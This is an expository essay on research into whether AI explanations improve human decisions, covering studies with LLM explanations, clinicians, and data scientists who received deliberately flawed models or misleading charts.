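*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanations increased reliance mostly when the prediction was wrong. People shown only the prediction were clearly more likely to follow it when it was correct. In a condition labelled "Extreme Persuasion", people also took much longer to decide, without being more accurate.

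A short calculation shows how more reliance can leave accuracy unchanged. On yes-or-no questions, agreeing with correct advice makes a person right and agreeing with incorrect advice makes them wrong. If the advice is correct in a share $a$ of cases, and an explanation raises agreement by $r$ points when the advice is right and by $w$ points when it is wrong, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = a\,r - (1-a)\,w$$

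Suppose the advice is right 80 per cent of the time. If an explanation raises agreement with right advice by 2 percentage points and with wrong advice by 8, the change in accuracy is 1.6 − 1.6, or zero. If it raises both by 5 points, accuracy goes up by 3 points, although the explanation has not helped anyone tell good advice from bad. An explanation helps people catch mistakes only if it makes them agree less often with wrong advice.

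In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that many earlier studies reporting that explanations improved people's decisions had used models much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would therefore have helped. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the model, while the model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

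Bansal and colleagues chose test questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave short written arguments for the logic questions. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence. The explanations often raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

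In a pilot with 150 people, participants were less likely to follow wrong advice when they saw highlighted evidence for both verdicts than when they saw it only for the model's verdict. For example, if only the praise at the start of a beer review was highlighted, a reader could easily overlook the complaint at the end. The team then highlighted both sides only when the model was unsure, but this did not significantly improve overall accuracy either.

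*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that separates the two effects by revealing the prediction and its explanation in stages. It concludes that which kind of support works depends on the task, and that researchers should measure whether people recover from errors as well as how confident they feel.

### Doctors with good and bad advice

The results of medical studies are also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it is no substitute for pooling the effect sizes. The review also found that explanations sometimes lowered clinicians' trust when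 the advice was wrong, as good explanations should.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the clearer gains from explanations. The 76 dermatologists in the study had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless spots) of 79.9 per cent when they saw only a model's predictions, and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations. The effect was small (0.29 standard deviations) and uneven. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

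*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

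*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model has a systematic fault, which these averages do not show. The randomised study involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant did two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction.

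| Advice | Change from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This is not good evidence that they helped, but the interval also includes a recovery of more than half of the loss.

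The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the faults. The model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch this, a doctor had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that the model was detecting the patient's age, and conclude that it was using age instead of signs of pneumonia. A sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80" would have been much easier to object to. The experiment tested only heatmaps, so its result does not apply to written explanations like this one.

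Some explanations have helped people reject wrong advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training who interpreted radiology reports. When participants and the model had both got a case wrong, seeing the model's explanation moved participants towards the right answer. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own judgment. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice ($a = 1$ in the formula above), so any explanation that made people agree more would have looked helpful.

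### Developers looking for faults

Explanations have a better record while a model is still under development. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, the inventors of LIME, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier. After seeing which parts of the pictures it relied on, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, and the fault was obvious once the snow was highlighted, but explanations are meant to help people catch this kind of mistake.

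In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census records. For 10 per cent of the people with high incomes, the researchers had replaced the true age with 38, the average, as a careless programmer might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions therefore jumped at 38. Four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six common problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

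Some of the others rationalised what they saw, although their job was to question the model. One said of the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, one participant did the same, saying the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit.

Kaur and colleagues also gave about half of the survey participants charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the true charts, and few expressed suspicion. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

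The kind of model also mattered. Some participants examined a readable model with a separate curve for each input, like the one that revealed the asthma problem in the pneumonia records, while others used SHAP to examine a less readable model. Those with the readable model interpreted their charts more accurately and were more sceptical when the labels were wrong. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a way to use this advantage even when the final model has to be opaque. Developers first train a readable model to find faults in the data, then correct them and train the more accurate model. The article adds that too much detail can backfire, citing an earlier study in which transparent models sometimes made it harder for non-experts to notice mistakes.

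### Where explanations have helped

The experiments differ in many ways, so any account of why explanations helped in some and not in others is partly a guess. Still, the people who caught faults usually knew something that conflicted with the explanation. The students knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf, and doctors who saw the curve for asthma knew that asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians also knew that old age is not pneumonia, but they had to work out from a coloured X-ray that the model was treating it as pneumonia.

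Developers can also look at many cases, where a systematic fault keeps reappearing, and can repair the model when they find it. A doctor with one patient sees the fault once, while trying to make a diagnosis, and may think of a plausible reason for it.

A loan officer at the bank would be in the doctor's position. Suppose that before the refusal goes out, the officer reads that six changes of address took three points off the seasonal worker's score. The explanation is faithful and easy to follow, but the officer probably already believes that people who move often are bad risks, and so has no reason to object. The seasonal worker has a reason but no power over the decision. The officer could learn her reason by phoning to ask why she moved and whether the missed payment was hers.
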